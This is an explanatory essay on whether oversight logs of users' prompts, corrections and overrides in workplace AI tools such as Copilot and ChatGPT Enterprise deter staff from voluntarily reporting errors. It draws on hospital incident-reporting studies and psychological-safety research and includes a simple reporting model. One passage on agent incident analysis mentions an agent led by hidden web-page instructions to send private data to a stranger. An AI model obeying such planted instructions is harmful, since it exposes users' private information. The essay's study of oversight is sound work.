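# How logging users' errors for AI oversight may suppress the reporting it relies on

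## What do AI systems record about their users, and who can read it?

Many AI systems record what people do with them at work. The record may contain the questions an employee typed, the AI's answers, the files the AI opened and the times the employee ignored its advice. An oversight log is a record of this kind that the system keeps automatically so that people can check the AI. It covers the AI's own actions and what its users asked, accepted, corrected or overrode.

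Checking an AI system also depends on users speaking up. A worker may voluntarily report an error, a concern or a near miss, which is an error or hazard that could have caused harm but did not. A worker may also escalate a doubt or problem, which means passing it to someone with the authority to act on it. Software cannot collect these reports and escalations in the background, because the worker has to decide to speak and often has to admit a mistake.

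People might ask fewer questions and admit fewer mistakes if these are logged in a file that a manager or a court can open. The people in charge of the AI would then know less than they did before, or at least know different things. Whether this happens depends partly on what the logs contain and who can open them.

### What a log can hold

A hypothetical hospital nurse gives out drugs with the help of an AI medication assistant. The assistant answers questions about doses and warns when a prescription looks wrong. The nurse can override the warning, and the assistant stores every question and override.

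One night the nurse asks the assistant how fast a potassium drip may run, something the hospital expects every nurse on that ward to know. Half an hour later the assistant warns that a dose is too high for a patient's weight. He overrides the warning within four seconds because he weighed the patient that evening and knows the weight on file is out of date.

| What the log stores | Example from the nurse's shift | What a reader might conclude |
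|---|---|---|
| Question (the "prompt") | How fast may this drip run? | The nurse lacks basic knowledge, or checks carefully |
| Answer | The assistant's figure and the source it used | The AI made an error, if the figure is wrong |
| Correction | "No, I meant the other patient" | The AI misunderstood, or the nurse asked badly |
| Rejected advice | The nurse ignores a suggestion to ring the pharmacist | Sound judgement, or carelessness |
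| Override | The nurse dismisses the weight warning | A false alarm, or a dangerous shortcut |
| Time taken | Four seconds | Confidence, or failure to read the warning |
| Identity | Name, ward, device, hour | Whom to ask about it, or whom to blame |

Some entries record the AI's errors, such as a wrong figure or a failed search, and the version of the model that made them. Others record the nurse's errors, such as accepting a wrong answer or dismissing a good warning. An override can reflect an error by either. On this night the AI was wrong because it used an old weight, but someone reading only the log would see that the nurse dismissed a dosage warning in four seconds and couldn't tell whether he had been careless.

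A user's typed messages can reveal more than his clicks. Suppose he writes that he gave the ten o'clock dose at midnight and asks what to watch for. The question is sensible, but it leaves a record of him admitting an error in his own words, with his name and the time attached.

Employers can hold even the time a task takes against a worker. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose clinic timed her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. The clinic used ordinary workplace tracking, not an AI log, but an AI log that timestamps every entry would supply the same kind of data.

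### What Microsoft keeps

The nurse's assistant is designed to store everything, but real products keep less complete records. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, keeps records of its use in two places.

If an organisation has auditing switched on, Microsoft adds an entry to an audit log whenever someone uses Copilot. The entry identifies the user, the time and the program. It lists the files and emails that Copilot opened to produce its answer, along with any confidentiality labels on them, and can name the model. It also has a field for whether the prompt was an attempted "jailbreak", which means talking the AI out of its safety rules. Microsoft keeps these entries for 180 days by default, though licences and settings can change that.

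The audit log contains an identification number for the prompt and another for the answer, but not the text of either. One Microsoft overview says that the log captures prompts and responses, which a reader could easily take to mean the text. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026) by davidrobbins, a more specific guide on the company's security blog, clarifies that the log shows that an exchange took place and that the text has to be found elsewhere.

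The words are stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. According to Microsoft, neither users nor administrators are meant to open this folder directly, but compliance administrators can search it with eDiscovery tools, which organisations use to find electronic evidence for lawsuits and investigations. They may still be able to search a chat after the user deletes it. If the organisation's policy is to keep messages for 30 days, a prompt deleted on day 10 stays searchable until day 30 and usually for some days after that. A legal hold on the mailbox prevents the final deletion. If the employee leaves and the organisation deletes the account, messages under a retention policy move to an inactive mailbox, which investigators can also search.

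Because the prompts are stored in the same mailbox as email, they also turn up in searches that have nothing to do with AI. As davidrobbins points out, a broad search of a mailbox returns Copilot conversations unless the searcher filters them out. The searcher can also choose to include the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after a match. If the nurse's hospital kept his questions this way, an investigator searching for the name of one drug could also read what he had asked about another.

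Line managers do not automatically get access to an employee's prompts and responses. Under the permissions Microsoft has published for one of its tools for reviewing AI use (a version it has since replaced), even a global administrator, who otherwise has broad technical powers, needs an additional role to read them. This is a real barrier, but the organisation decides who gets the role. A manager who wanted the text would normally have to go through compliance, security or legal staff.

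Those staff also have other reasons to look at users' conversations. Microsoft offers Communication Compliance, which checks prompts and answers for things like harassment or the sharing of sensitive information, and Insider Risk Management, which looks for signs of data theft or risky AI use. Both can replace usernames with pseudonyms and limit access by role. An employer can therefore use material from the same conversations to investigate both the AI and the employee, with different people reading it under different rules.

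Copilot's records are less detailed than the nurse's in one respect, because none of the common audit fields that Microsoft lists shows whether the user accepted, corrected or ignored an answer. A typed correction is recorded as another prompt. If the user closes the window and writes the paragraph themselves, those fields don't record it. An organisation that builds its own assistant with Copilot Studio, as a hospital might, could choose to record more. Microsoft says that customers cannot disable the collection of activity in Copilot Studio, although they can switch off the audit logs and prevent the retention of message text.

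### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI gives employers direct access to more of the conversation. *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced a connection that let the owner of a workspace, the top role in a customer's account, obtain a time-stamped record of conversations, uploaded files and the "memories" that ChatGPT stores about a user. The connection has since become part of the Compliance Platform, which serves large organisations and universities.

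According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the platform currently supplies logs that allow new entries but no changes to old ones, and customers can feed them into outside software for security monitoring or legal searches. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, but an employer may download them continuously and store them for as long as its own policies provide. The logs include chats that an employee has locked with a PIN, which keeps out someone who picks up the employee's laptop but does not affect authorised access through the platform.

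By default, few people can read the messages themselves. Only a workspace owner can grant access, and OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, a notice to users, states that Enterprise administrators do not get it from their title alone. The notice also states that an organisation's administrator may be able to see, export, keep or delete prompts, files, answers and conversation history, as well as sign-in and device details.

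Users did not always get such a clear warning. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares successive versions of companies' terms, recorded a change to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page in late May 2026. The old text said that within an organisation only end users could view their conversations. The new text says that administrators can view, export and delete them. The old text seems to conflict with a tool OpenAI had offered since 2024, which gave workspace owners access to conversations. An employee who relied on the old page would have misunderstood who could read the chats.

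In ChatGPT Business, a plan for smaller customers, colleagues do not automatically see one another's chats, but workspace owners can export a member's data where that option is available, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. When ChatGPT works as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, the record also includes the agent's instructions and schedule, details of each run, the messages it wrote and the files it made, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

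Organizations can learn something about AI use without reading anyone's chats. OpenAI's Task insights, a feature for Enterprise and university customers, sorts conversations into broad categories of work and shows the totals without exposing individual prompts or users. At the hospital, these totals might show that the whole ward keeps asking about potassium drips, which would be a reason to arrange training, but they would not help anyone reconstruct what happened to a particular patient.

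### Why organisations keep logs

The strongest safety argument for detailed logs is that they help investigators reconstruct failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what investigators would need to explain a failure by an AI agent. Suppose an agent sends private information to a stranger. Someone may have hidden malicious instructions in a web page that the agent read. The developers may also have failed to screen out such text, or the agent may have misunderstood an ambiguous request. These faults need different fixes, and investigators often cannot tell them apart without the user's prompt and the log of what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues observe that existing databases of AI incidents usually lack this material because they rely on public information and voluntary contributions.

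Similarly, if the nurse's AI assistant gave a wrong dose, the hospital would want to know whether it retrieved an outdated weight, misread the question, or answered correctly about the wrong patient.

Employers also keep chat logs for reasons that have less to do with the AI. When OpenAI launched its compliance tools, it cited the need to follow financial, health and data protection rules, prepare for lawsuits, and prevent data leaks. A bank may want to keep all chats because its regulator might ask for them, even if no one there worries about the AI's mistakes.

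European Union law will soon require some logging. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III covers stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, while Annex I covers AI in products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices. Under Article 12, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people spot emerging risks or substantial changes in the system, as the German engineering association VDE explains in *EU AI Act* (2025), and they support monitoring by both the maker and the organisation that uses the system.

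Besides requiring built-in logging, the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires the provider, the company that makes the system, to keep the logs it controls (Article 19), and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same (Article 26). Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in use and employers to inform workers before introducing one. Article 72 requires the provider to gather and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.

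The logging and retention duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July, just before stand-alone systems would have had to comply on 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. If the nurse's assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, the later date applies. The hospital may still log before then for its own reasons, as users of Copilot and ChatGPT already do.

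The Act leaves fairly open how much information about the user such a log must contain. According to technical guidance from aai-institute, the Act does not specify which data to record. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is an exception because the log must identify the people who verified a match. Article 12 does not require a file on each employee's mistakes, and a hospital could plausibly meet the duty with a log that records far more about the assistant than about the nurse.

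Some researchers think such a log would miss too much. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that current logs concentrate on system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns between the person and the AI: confusion over who is responsible for what, oversight that nobody exercises, and misunderstandings that nobody repairs. The argument is persuasive in the nurse's case, because a record of the override alone leaves out his reason for it. But a log of how he doubted, checked and corrected the assistant would also reveal more about him, so the detail that improves oversight of the AI would give him more to worry about.

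### How a log could make people hold back

Logging users' errors might weaken what researchers call psychological safety, a team's shared belief that admitting errors, asking questions and raising concerns will not be held against anyone. It might also have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful behaviour because they expect to be watched or punished. For example, a nurse might stop asking about drip rates because the questions go on file.

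For the log to damage oversight in this way, four things have to happen in order:

1. The nurse knows that the assistant records his questions and overrides.
2. He expects someone to use the record against him.
3. He therefore asks less or admits less.
4. The people who oversee the assistant lose information they would otherwise have had.

Any of the steps by which logging might discourage reporting can fail. A user may not know about the record at all, because it is kept in a folder users cannot see. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* tells administrators that retention works silently and does "not change how users interact with Copilot or agents". That statement describes how the software is set up and is not based on evidence about behaviour. It could hold only while users remain unaware of the retention or unconcerned by it.

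Users who know about a record also may not fear it. The nurse may trust his ward manager, or assume that nobody has time to read thousands of questions about drips. Illingworth (2026) said in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that, as of September 2026, no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for the contents of prompts to an enterprise AI tool. But people can hold back merely because they assume a record exists. Illingworth, an academic, has never put anything personal into his institution's Copilot, though he says he has no evidence that anybody reads it. This is one person's habit, and it concerns private matters more than mistakes at work.

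A nurse who is afraid of having his question logged may still ask the assistant when a patient needs a drip and a wrong guess would be worse than an embarrassing log entry. If he avoids the assistant, the effect on oversight depends on where he takes the question instead. If he calls the pharmacist, someone with authority hears about the problem, perhaps sooner than anyone reading the log would have. But nobody at the hospital hears about it if he asks a chatbot on his own phone.

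Each link therefore needs its own test. A survey in which workers say they know about logging and dislike it is evidence of what they know and expect, but not of whether they behave differently. An experiment in which people ask fewer questions when someone is watching measures behaviour, but cannot show that a hospital would miss anything important. If voluntary reports fall after a new log is introduced, workers may be keeping quiet about mistakes or making fewer of them.

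The effect could shrink quickly with each step. In a hypothetical hospital where half the nurses know about the log, half of those expect it to hurt them, and half of that group withhold information as a result, one nurse in eight has changed behaviour. The loss would be more serious if those nurses tended to be the ones who had just made a serious mistake, because they have the most to tell and also the most reason to fear the record.

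## If the AI logs everything, why does oversight still need people to report?

When a nurse is too frightened to report a mistake that the assistant's log already shows, the hospital loses only what his report would have added. Hospitals are a good place to study how much that is, because they have long had two ways of finding out that care has hurt a patient. Staff can file an incident report, or a reviewer can go through the patient's record. Several teams have compared what the two methods find.

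### What staff report and what reviewers find

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for warning signs, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40 of them (14%).

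Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They had reported only 2 of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death, and nobody had reported four deaths from bleeding after blood-thinning drugs. The hospitals may have overlooked some reports, since the office asked two years later, but only a large number of missed reports would change this finding.

Hospital administrators hardly mentioned fear when explaining why staff had not reported events. They thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time, and administrators suspected that people were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 problems with catheters. These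 are the administrators' guesses, though, and a nurse who kept quiet out of fear probably wouldn't have told them.

Other researchers have used a more systematic search called the Global Trigger Tool, in which reviewers look for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote, and read further when they find one. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) tested it on 795 patient records from three US hospitals with strong safety programmes. Of 393 harmful events, reviewers using the tool found 354. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems contained 4.

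European results look similar. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues searched the files of 14 Dutch hospitals, including patients' complaints and legal claims, for 498 harmful events (*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, 2011). They found 18 in any of these files and 10 in staff reports. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues reviewed 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years at a hospital in Linköping, Sweden (*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, 2014).

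| Study | Sample | Harmful events | Events that staff had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 780 US Medicare patients, 2008 | 293 | 40 (14%) |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 records, three US hospitals, 2004 | 393 | 4 (1%) |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 5,375 records, 14 Dutch hospitals, 2004 | 498 | 10 (2%) |
| Rutberg and colleagues | 960 records, one Swedish hospital, 2009–2012 | 271 | 17 (6%) |

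The teams defined harm somewhat differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but all of them are low. An organisation that saw these figures might be tempted to stop asking for reports and just read the records.

The trigger tool relies on people, however, so the figures do not show that software finds more errors than people do. Trained staff, usually nurses and pharmacists, read the charts, and a physician signs off the result. When Classen and colleagues relied on an automated search of codes instead, they found about a tenth as many events. An AI log, like a patient's chart, may contain plenty of evidence, but a person or a program still has to recognise the errors in it.

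Staff also report many things that reviewers are not looking for. In the Dutch hospitals, staff filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, and only 12 concerned a harm that the reviewers identified. Over the four years of the Swedish study, the hospital received 24,834 reports, roughly one for every five admissions. Rutberg and colleagues conclude that reporting systems are strongest at identifying risks and near misses, while record review is much better at finding harm. *Identifying adverse drug events* compared a computer monitor, chart review and reports that researchers encouraged staff to make, across nine wards of one hospital for eight months. The computer found fewer drug injuries than chart review and many more than the reports, but there was little overlap among the injuries the three methods found.

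Hospitals have since added more surveillance but still miss many harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up published in 2025, examined harm among patients who left hospital in October 2018 and this time counted events captured by any detection system, not only incident reports. Hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events and captured 94, and the inspector general could not determine whether they had captured the rest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Record review had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, so more data had not solved the old problem of deciding what counts as harm.

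An AI log might do better than these comparisons suggest. Staff write much of a patient's chart themselves, so it can omit whatever they fail to notice or prefer not to write down, whereas the assistant records its own exchanges automatically. A language model could also read every entry, which no team of nurses could do with paper charts. But the data it searches may be inaccurate or may not fully represent the patient's care. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in the algorithms that already scan health records for missed diagnoses, and recommends combining several methods.

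### What a log leaves out

Ezell and colleagues, whose work on AI agents makes the strongest case for detailed logs, also explain where logs run out. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, for example its training data or its standing instructions.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a tool that stops working.
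- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws in what the agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

A full activity log helps with all three because it contains every component's inputs and outputs and the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. But investigators may also need facts that only the user has, such as the permissions the user gave the agent, account settings and the software on the user's machine. If an agent works in a browser, the log may not show whether someone agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these details.

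The log didn't show that the nurse who overrode the weight warning had weighed the patient that evening. Administrators told HHS OIG that they valued staff reports mainly because the people involved could describe the patient, the circumstances and the breakdowns behind an event in more detail than other methods provided. Witnesses may soon forget these conditions, as Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, so it is important to record them early.

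Many reports don't explain why an error happened either. Seferian and colleagues cite research in which only 32% to 65% of hospital incident reports gave usable insight into problems in working conditions. A report that a patient received the wrong dose and is now stable may add nothing to a good log. The hospital loses most when people stop filing the reports that explain errors.

A log also leaves out near misses that never reach the software. Suppose the assistant gives a drip rate for one strength of potassium solution, but the nurse sees from the label that the bag is a different strength and works out the right rate himself. The log shows only a question and a plausible answer. Unless he tells someone, the next nurse may get the same answer and not check the label.

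Wrong advice that a user accepts without comment also looks ordinary in the log. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) covers a discussion in which Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, described errors in AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. His organisation found several errors in each consultation it evaluated, including omissions of important information. Someone reading the finished note cannot spot such an omission unless they were in the room or have a recording.

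Ratwani also described simulations in which physicians replied to patients with the help of an AI draft that contained an error. Three-quarters of the physicians missed it. In a real system, the log would have shown them accepting the draft, just as it would have for a correct one. But this only partly supports voluntary reporting, because the physicians could not have reported an error they had not noticed. A pharmacist, a colleague or the patient would have had to catch it later.

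Staff who notice a problem might not realise that AI was involved. According to Nicoleta Economou, who directs the AI evaluation and governance programme at Duke Health, many AI safety problems stay invisible unless users happen to report them, and hospitals often have no consistent way to connect an event to a particular AI system. Duke is adding a flag to its safety reporting form so that staff can mark AI involvement. MedStar's form already has something similar, which Ratwani called "a weak solution" because staff may blame a different cause.

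A log can help people investigate an error once someone has reported it. If a nurse reports a strange dose at ten o'clock, an investigator can check the log to see whether the assistant suggested it, even if the nurse never considered the assistant's role. OpenAI's feedback process works similarly, according to Ezell and colleagues. A user who complains can include the conversation's identification number, so the company knows which of its many conversations to examine and can find the matching logs.

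People need to report an incident while its log still exists. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. Under such a rule, if a nurse hesitates for six weeks before reporting an incident, the hospital could lose the log as well as the chance to hear his account while his memory is fresh.

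### How much silence would cancel the gain?

Logging reveals errors that nobody would have reported, but it may also deter people from reporting others. A simple model shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose that staff and their assistant make 1,000 errors a year. Before logging, staff report a share *r* of the errors, and the hospital learns of no others. After logging begins, the log captures a share *v* and someone recognises them as errors. Staff still report a share *s* of the remaining errors. The share that the hospital knows about then changes from *r* to:

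*v* + (1 − *v*)*s*

The hospital knows about fewer errors than before if this is smaller than *r*. Subtracting *v* from both sides and dividing by (1 − *v*) gives the condition:

*s* < (*r* − *v*) / (1 − *v*)

If staff used to report 30% of errors and the log reveals 20%, the threshold is 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125. The table shows what happens at different levels of reporting. In its last column, staff don't bother to report errors the log has already captured.

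| Share of remaining errors that staff report | Errors the hospital knows about | Errors that a person has explained |
|---|---|---|
| Before logging (30% of all errors) | 300 | 300 |
| 30% | 440 | 240 |
| 20% | 360 | 160 |
| 12.5% | 300 | 100 |
| 10% | 280 | 80 |

The total number of known errors is a poor guide to what the hospital has lost. When reporting of unlogged errors falls to 20%, the hospital knows about 60 more errors than it did before logging, but it has a person's account of only 160, about half as many as before. At 10%, the total is only 20 lower than before logging, but the number of errors explained by a person is 220 lower, at 80. If staff also reported a tenth of the logged errors, that number would rise to 100.

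Reporting rates in the hospital studies are so low that logging might never reduce the total number of known errors. If staff report 14% of 1,000 errors and the log reveals 20%, the hospital would know about 200 instead of 140 even if everyone stopped reporting. But it would have no first-hand explanation for any of them. People who mainly want to count errors would accept that trade, but it might not be acceptable to those who have to find out why the errors happen.

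The model counts a misspelt name and a fatal overdose as one error each, so it would understate the damage if people mostly hid serious mistakes. It assumes that every report explains something, which Seferian and colleagues' figures contradict. It also holds the number of errors constant, although people might work more carefully, or more nervously, when they know about the log. And *v* could shrink if staff took their riskier questions to a chatbot on their own phones.

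The least obvious assumption is about how many of the logged errors staff used to report. To measure suppression, *s* should be compared with the old reporting rate for the errors the log misses. That rate may be lower than the overall 30%, because the log may capture the errors that staff used to report most. Suppose that 150 of the original 300 reports concerned errors that the log now captures. Staff were then reporting only 150 of the other 800 errors, or about 19%, before anything changed. The threshold is still 12.5%, so reporting of these errors has to fall by only a third before the hospital knows less than it did. If staff used to report all 200 of the logged errors, the log adds nothing to the total and any drop in reporting reduces it.

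A hospital should therefore want a log that captures errors people don't report. The small overlap in *Identifying adverse drug events* suggests that a log might do this, though that study covered drug injuries, not an AI assistant. A hospital can also try to raise reporting directly. Khan and colleagues describe a programme that gave physicians reminders, scheduled time for reflection and monthly progress reports, and the physicians reported more suspected diagnostic errors.

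### How an organisation could tell that people are holding back

A hospital that introduces logging cannot judge its effect on reporting from the number of reports alone. Ten of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed said that their data were sometimes hard to interpret, since more reports of one kind of event could mean more events or better reporting. A drop in reports is just as ambiguous, and may have little to do with the log. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2025) lists lack of time, long forms and lack of feedback among the known reasons for not reporting, alongside fear of blame.

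One useful measure is the number of sole-source reports, voluntary reports of events the organisation would not otherwise have known about. According to DOT OIG's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), about half of the event reports in a US programme for air traffic controllers concerned events missing from the official database, although local managers already knew about a few of them.

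The share of reports that are sole-source can mislead if the hospital doesn't also track their number. In the earlier example, the hospital has 1,000 errors, of which the log reveals 200. If staff report 30% of all errors, they file 300 reports, and 240 of those, or 80%, are sole-source. If fear cuts reporting to 10%, they file 100 reports, and 80% are still sole-source. If they also stop reporting errors the log has captured, they file only the 80 sole-source reports, and the share rises to 100% even though the number has fallen from 240 to 80. The hospital should therefore track how many sole-source reports it receives for a given amount of work, such as 1,000 shifts.

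The hospital can also compare reports with logged events of the same type. Suppose a pharmacist reviews the log and finds 50 mistaken overrides of dose warnings each month. Staff used to report 15 of the 50 and now report 5. The drop can't be due to fewer mistakes. Staff may have decided that there is no point in reporting what the hospital already has on file, much as administrators suspected that some staff left reports to a colleague. The hospital could tell staff that a log entry doesn't replace a report and see whether reporting recovers.

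This comparison has no baseline if staff start to fear the log as soon as it is introduced. A regular review of patient records can provide one, because reviewers can apply the same method before and after the log is introduced. Linköping's monthly review, which kept the same team throughout, is a good model, but it was small. Only 17 of the harmful events it identified in four years had a matching report, or about four a year. Even a drop by half would have been indistinguishable from chance. To detect such a drop, a hospital would need a much larger sample or a more common kind of error.

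A statistical shortcut uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate the total number of errors, including those on neither list. Say the log contains 120 errors, staff report 80, and 40 appear on both lists. Staff have reported a third of the logged errors. If they report a third of all errors, the 80 reports imply a total of 240:

120 × 80 / 40 = 240

The method works only if people are equally likely to report an error whether or not the log contains it. Logging could easily change that. Suppose that the true total stays at 240 but staff now report half as many of the logged errors, 20 instead of 40, and as many of the others as before. They file 60 reports in all, and the estimate becomes:

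120 × 60 / 20 = 360

The hospital would conclude that errors had risen by half when only reporting had changed. The method would fail differently if staff reported half as many errors of every kind. They would then file 40 reports, 20 of them about logged errors, and the estimate would return to the correct 240. But the hospital would know about 140 separate errors instead of 160, and the estimate would not show that drop.

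Introducing the log in some wards before others would provide stronger evidence. The hospital would choose the order at random and compare wards with and without logging in the same months, so that a bad flu season or a new reporting form would affect both groups. Seferian and colleagues have begun a broadly similar trial, which randomly assigns 20 nursing units to either a programme that encourages better incident reports or usual care. It does not test logging, but it shows that a hospital can randomise whole units.

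In a trial of logging, every ward would need the same AI assistant from the start, so that the effect of the log isn't mixed with the effect of the assistant. If the hospital has to keep a log on every ward, it could vary whether the log identifies the user. Nurses who move between wards could spoil the comparison, because those who get used to being careful on a logged ward may stay careful on the next one. With only about 20 wards, the hospital might detect only a large effect.

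If reports fell on the logged wards while record reviewers found as many errors there as elsewhere, the hospital would have good evidence that the log had caused the drop. It would still have to ask the nurses whether they were afraid to report or thought the log had made their reports unnecessary.

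## Does feeling safe make people report their mistakes?

It is easier to get nurses to report again if they think the log has made their reports unnecessary than if they are afraid. Much of the research on this fear starts with Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, and a result that was the opposite of what she expected.

### Better-led units had more known errors

In 1996 Edmondson published a comparison of drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. She expected units with better leaders and better working relationships to have fewer errors. They had more, according to Psych Safety's online summary of the study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

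For six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts and visiting the units every day, and by taking confidential written reports from staff. The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 per 1,000 patient days in one unit to 23.7 in another. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 staff about their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 replied. Units whose staff rated the manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

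Edmondson thought staff under good managers were probably more willing to reveal their mistakes, rather than more likely to make them, and she had some evidence for this. Errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also turned up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If the well-led units had been more careless, more errors should have turned up in their charts too. The pattern also held when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were.

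A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, then observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers in the more open units often wore scrubs instead of business suits and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

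With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson also had a more direct measure of how willing staff were to report errors, but its correlation with detected errors (0.55) was not significant. She acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. The study is still a good reason not to rank wards by the number of errors on file, because staff on the ward with the most may just be more honest about them.

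### What people risk by speaking up

People may keep quiet about a mistake even when their team would benefit from hearing about it. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, explains this partly by the damage to their image. A person who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent, which can affect their promotions, pay or assignments if the listener has a say in them. Asking a basic question may also make someone look ignorant, and challenging a colleague's decision may make them look disruptive.

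The person who speaks up usually faces these consequences at once, while any benefit goes to the whole team later. A nurse who doesn't know how fast a potassium drip may run can avoid most of the embarrassment by asking the AI assistant instead of a colleague, but only as long as he believes no colleague will read the question.

Edmondson studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer to see whether teams behave differently when people fear these costs less. (Some web pages, including Third Bit's *Psychological Safety*, wrongly place this study in a hospital, perhaps by confusing it with the earlier one.) The teams' work ranged from production to sales and product development, and 427 members filled in a survey. They rated their team's psychological safety, for example whether the team held mistakes against people and whether it was safe to take a risk. Ratings tended to be similar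 within a team and to differ between teams, which suggests that psychological safety is a property of the team and not just of its individual members.

Members also rated their team's "learning behaviour", which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Two or three outside managers who received each team's work rated its learning behaviour and performance.

Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour when members rated that behaviour, and 35% when outside managers did. The higher figure probably overstates the link, because the same people rated both safety and learning, and a contented team may rate itself highly on everything. The managers' ratings avoid that problem, though the managers saw less of what went on. When Edmondson analysed psychological safety alongside the leader's coaching, the team's resources and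 its confidence in its own ability, only psychological safety remained significant. Teams with more learning behaviour also got better performance ratings from outsiders.

In interviews, a woman on a team that stained furniture parts recalled that when the next people in the production process found drips on a part, her colleagues used to respond by watching for something those people had done wrong. Now her team said thanks and fixed the drips, because they believed the others wanted a better product and weren't trying to put them down. By contrast, a member of a team that produced brochures complained that the leader didn't want to know when things were going badly.

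The study can't show whether feeling safe leads people to discuss errors or whether people come to feel safe after discussing a few errors without getting into trouble. It also measured a general habit of openness, without counting how many mistakes people made or how many they admitted.

### Later hospital studies disagree

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, searched for studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures, such as infections or recorded errors, and not just with staff's opinions of how safe their care was. They found nine studies with 17,926 participants, mostly nurses. Eight of the studies came from the United States. Five found a significant relationship, but the reviewers could not draw a clear overall conclusion.

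The five significant results differ in direction. Staff physically restrained patients more often in psychiatric units where they felt less psychologically safe, but secluded patients more often in units where they felt safer. In a study of 318 hospital employees, workgroups with higher psychological safety had fewer reported medical errors, which looks like the reverse of Edmondson's 1996 result. Those groups may have made fewer errors, or they may have resolved errors among themselves without filing a report.

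Montgomery and colleagues summarise a study of Belgian nurses as finding fewer reported treatment errors where psychological safety was higher. *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012), an Infection Control Today news story about the same research, says that nurses who feel safe are more likely to report an error, and that this ultimately reduces the error rate. Both accounts could be right. If nurses report a larger share of their errors but make far fewer of them, the number of reports falls.

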